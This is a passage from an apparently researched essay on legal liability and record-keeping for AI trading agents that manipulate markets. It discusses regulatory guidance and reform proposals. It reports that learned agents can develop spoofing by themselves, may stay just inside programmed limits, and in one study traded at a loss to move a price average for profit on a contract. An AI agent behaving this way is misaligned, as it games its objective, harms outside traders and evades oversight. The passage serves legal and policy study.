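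The FMSB recommends that firms concentrate on monitoring what their models do as the models become harder to explain. This is sensible, but it makes surveillance more important, and a firm that follows the advice and then ignores its alerts has little else to rely on. The paper also says that fully autonomous AI is not yet found in wholesale markets, where human traders can still intervene. That claim is based on discussions with FMSB members, who have an interest in making it, and it does not cover retail customers who connect agents to their brokerage accounts.

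In March 2026 the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) told firms to establish clear accountability for AI and to test it rigorously before use. It reported that some firms' surveillance had incomplete data, badly set alerts and weak testing. Firms and trading venues sent the FCA 3,806 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2025, of which 82% concerned insider dealing, leaving fewer than 700 for all kinds of manipulation. Manipulation may be rarer than insider dealing, or firms may be worse at detecting it.

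*FCA chief* (Investment Week, 2026) reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in October that AI had magnified the risk of market abuse. The regulator published guidance on AI agents the next month, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money or make investment decisions. Firms must work out which of these activities need authorisation. *FCA warning on agentic AI* (Professional Adviser, 2026) adds that regulatory obligations stay with the firm and its senior managers. A firm therefore could not blame the agent. But the guidance is mainly about consumer products, and saying that the firm is responsible does not settle whether it is responsible for manipulation or only for poor supervision.

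Other public warnings in 2026 were about crashes. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could cause a market meltdown, and Democrats on a House committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about agents that make the same trades at once. Loss limits and trading pauses would help with that danger but would do little about a single agent that spoofs quietly.

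### Proposals to change the law

*The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (Yadav, 2016) argues that none of three liability standards suits automated trading well: intent and recklessness, negligence, and strict liability, which requires no fault. *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how hard it is to prove intent to deceive when an algorithm has developed the manipulative pattern by itself.

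The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US bill of December 2023, would have removed the scienter requirement for anyone who deploys AI, unless they "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation (Rauterberg, 2025, *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*). Rauterberg regards this as close to a negligence standard. The invented firm would probably be liable under it, because leaving an inbox unread would be unlikely to count as a reasonable step. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

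Market makers would have good reason to object. In most fraud, intent measures how blameworthy an act is, but in spoofing it also distinguishes the offence from an honest cancelled order, as the two sellers show. If a law drops the intent requirement without replacing it, any firm that cancels most of its orders may have to defend itself with paperwork. Supporters can answer that the authority would still have to prove a violation before the firm had to prove its precautions. For a learned agent, the authority could prove the violation by replay, showing that the large orders depended on other traders' reactions. An honest market maker's agent would pass that test because it cancels when prices move.

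Another approach is to define manipulation by its effects. In his dissertation on EU law, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) recommends a definition based on harm. He cites Michael Barr and colleagues as advocates of a definition with no mental element. One version he discusses would prohibit trading that puts pressure on prices without information to justify it.

That would be hard on a pension fund that sells shares to pay its pensioners, because it has no information about the shares and its sale may push the price down. Azzutti accepts that regulators would have to define adequate information, and that this is far from easy. He argues that in return firms would get clearer limits, which developers could program into their agents. But an agent trained for profit might then learn to stay just inside the limits, as the agents that Byrd steered away from spoofing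 may have done.

A test based on harm also depends on whose harm counts. Rauterberg, Barr and others trained agents that held a contract tied to a market's average price. The agents learned to trade at a loss in that market because moving the average earned them more on the contract. The other traders in the market gained overall, since the agents were overpaying them, and had no reason to complain. The losers were outsiders with contracts tied to the same average. A test limited to the people who traded with the agents would have missed those losses.

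In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Gina-Gail Fletcher proposes basing liability on both harm and recklessness. She argues that an algorithm cannot form scienter and that the intent of the person behind it is often nearly impossible to prove, so the present law encourages manipulators to use algorithms to avoid liability. Her rule would cover the invented firm if its failure to read the alerts was reckless. Hindsight can distort that judgment, because the risk looks obvious once a program designed for legitimate trading has caused a sudden price fall in a thin market. The recklessness requirement protects firms from liability for ordinary accidents, provided that courts judge the risk by what the firm could see at the time.

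Azzutti would go further and make a reckless company criminally liable, and would require the company to prove that it was not reckless. The company could admit the failure and cooperate. To contest the charge, it would need documents showing that it took proper precautions and had a legitimate business reason for the trades. Being unable to explain the agent's behaviour would be enough on its own to show that the company used the technology recklessly.

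Reversing the burden of proof is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights held that criminal cases may use presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits. Even a careful firm may be unable to explain why a neural network placed a particular order. Azzutti argues that without the reversal, a firm could insist that its agent was under control and leave the authorities with an almost impossible task. A narrower rule would keep most of the benefit. It would require the firm to explain how it tested and monitored the agent, which the firm can do, but not what happened inside the network.

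Azzutti proposes strict liability for regulatory rather than criminal penalties. Even a firm with excellent controls would be liable if its agent discovered a new way to manipulate the market, which looks like punishing an accident. He therefore suggests capping the fines, perhaps at the profit the firm made or the loss it avoided. Firms could insure themselves if insurers can price the risk.

Capping the fine at the firm's profit makes the rule fairer but weakens it as a deterrent. If regulators catch one such case in four, a firm that makes £200,000 each time repays an average of £50,000 per case and keeps £150,000. The capped fine would work only alongside a separate penalty for poor controls, so that careless firms lost more than the careful ones, who would lose only their profit.

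Yavar Bathaee rejects strict liability because he thinks it would stifle innovation and keep out small firms. His paper *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018) proposes a sliding scale instead. Courts would keep the usual tests of intent when people supervise an AI system or can understand how it works, and relax them when it is autonomous or opaque. A firm might respond by hiring a nominal supervisor, so a court would have to ask whether that person understood the alerts and had the authority to stop trading. In the invented case, nobody supervised the system, so the relaxed test would apply.

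All these proposals would make ignorance less useful as a defence. Under current US fraud rules, a firm that never checks its agent's orders is safer from a charge of deliberate manipulation than one that checks them and hesitates to act. A defence of reasonable steps reverses this, because only a firm that has checked the orders can use it.

### The records a firm would need to keep

None of these rules would work well if the evidence no longer existed. RTS 6 already requires firms to record what each material change to their trading software was, when it happened, and who made and approved it. That suits a program whose behaviour changes when somebody edits the code, but more training can make a learned agent behave quite differently without any change to the code, so a firm should count retraining as a material change. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly documented what counted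 as a material change, even for ordinary algorithms.

| Record | What to keep | What it could settle later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model versions | Saved parameters, inputs, memory and the dates each version traded | Which policy placed the orders, and whether an expert can replay it |
| Rewards and prompts | Every version, including rejected drafts, with reasons for changes | Whether anyone rewarded or requested misleading orders |
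| Simulator | Its code, its data and the rules by which simulated traders reacted | Whether the agent trained against traders whom a large order could fool |
| Test results | Fill and cancellation rates by order size, including failed tests | What staff knew before launch |
| Alerts | When each one appeared, who opened it and what they did | When the firm learned of the pattern |
| Decisions | Who approved the launch, and who chose to continue or stop, with reasons | Whose knowledge and purpose a court should examine |

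An agent that keeps learning while it trades is harder to record. A policy with 50 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes. Saving it every minute of an eight-hour day would take 96 gigabytes, while saving it every hour would take 1.6 gigabytes. The firm could save it hourly and keep the market data, the order of the updates and the starting values of its random number generators. An expert could then rebuild the versions in between, if the software gives the same results each time.

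The firm also needs to keep its records for longer than RTS 6 requires. The standard makes high-frequency firms keep their order records for five years, which is shorter than the delay before the Mizuho hearing and the ten years that US prosecutors have to bring some wire fraud charges. The firm should also be able to prove that nobody has altered the files, for example by giving an outside party a digital fingerprint of each file on the day the file is created.

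Strict record-keeping could discourage people from writing down awkward questions. An engineer who wonders why the large orders never fill may ask a colleague in person instead. Regulators can limit this by requiring firms to run the fill-rate test itself, so that failing to run it is a breach. Courts can also draw conclusions from missing evidence, as Mr Justice Snowden did about the algorithm that the Da Vinci traders destroyed. But if a firm never saved its model, a court would first have to decide whether the firm had a duty to save it.
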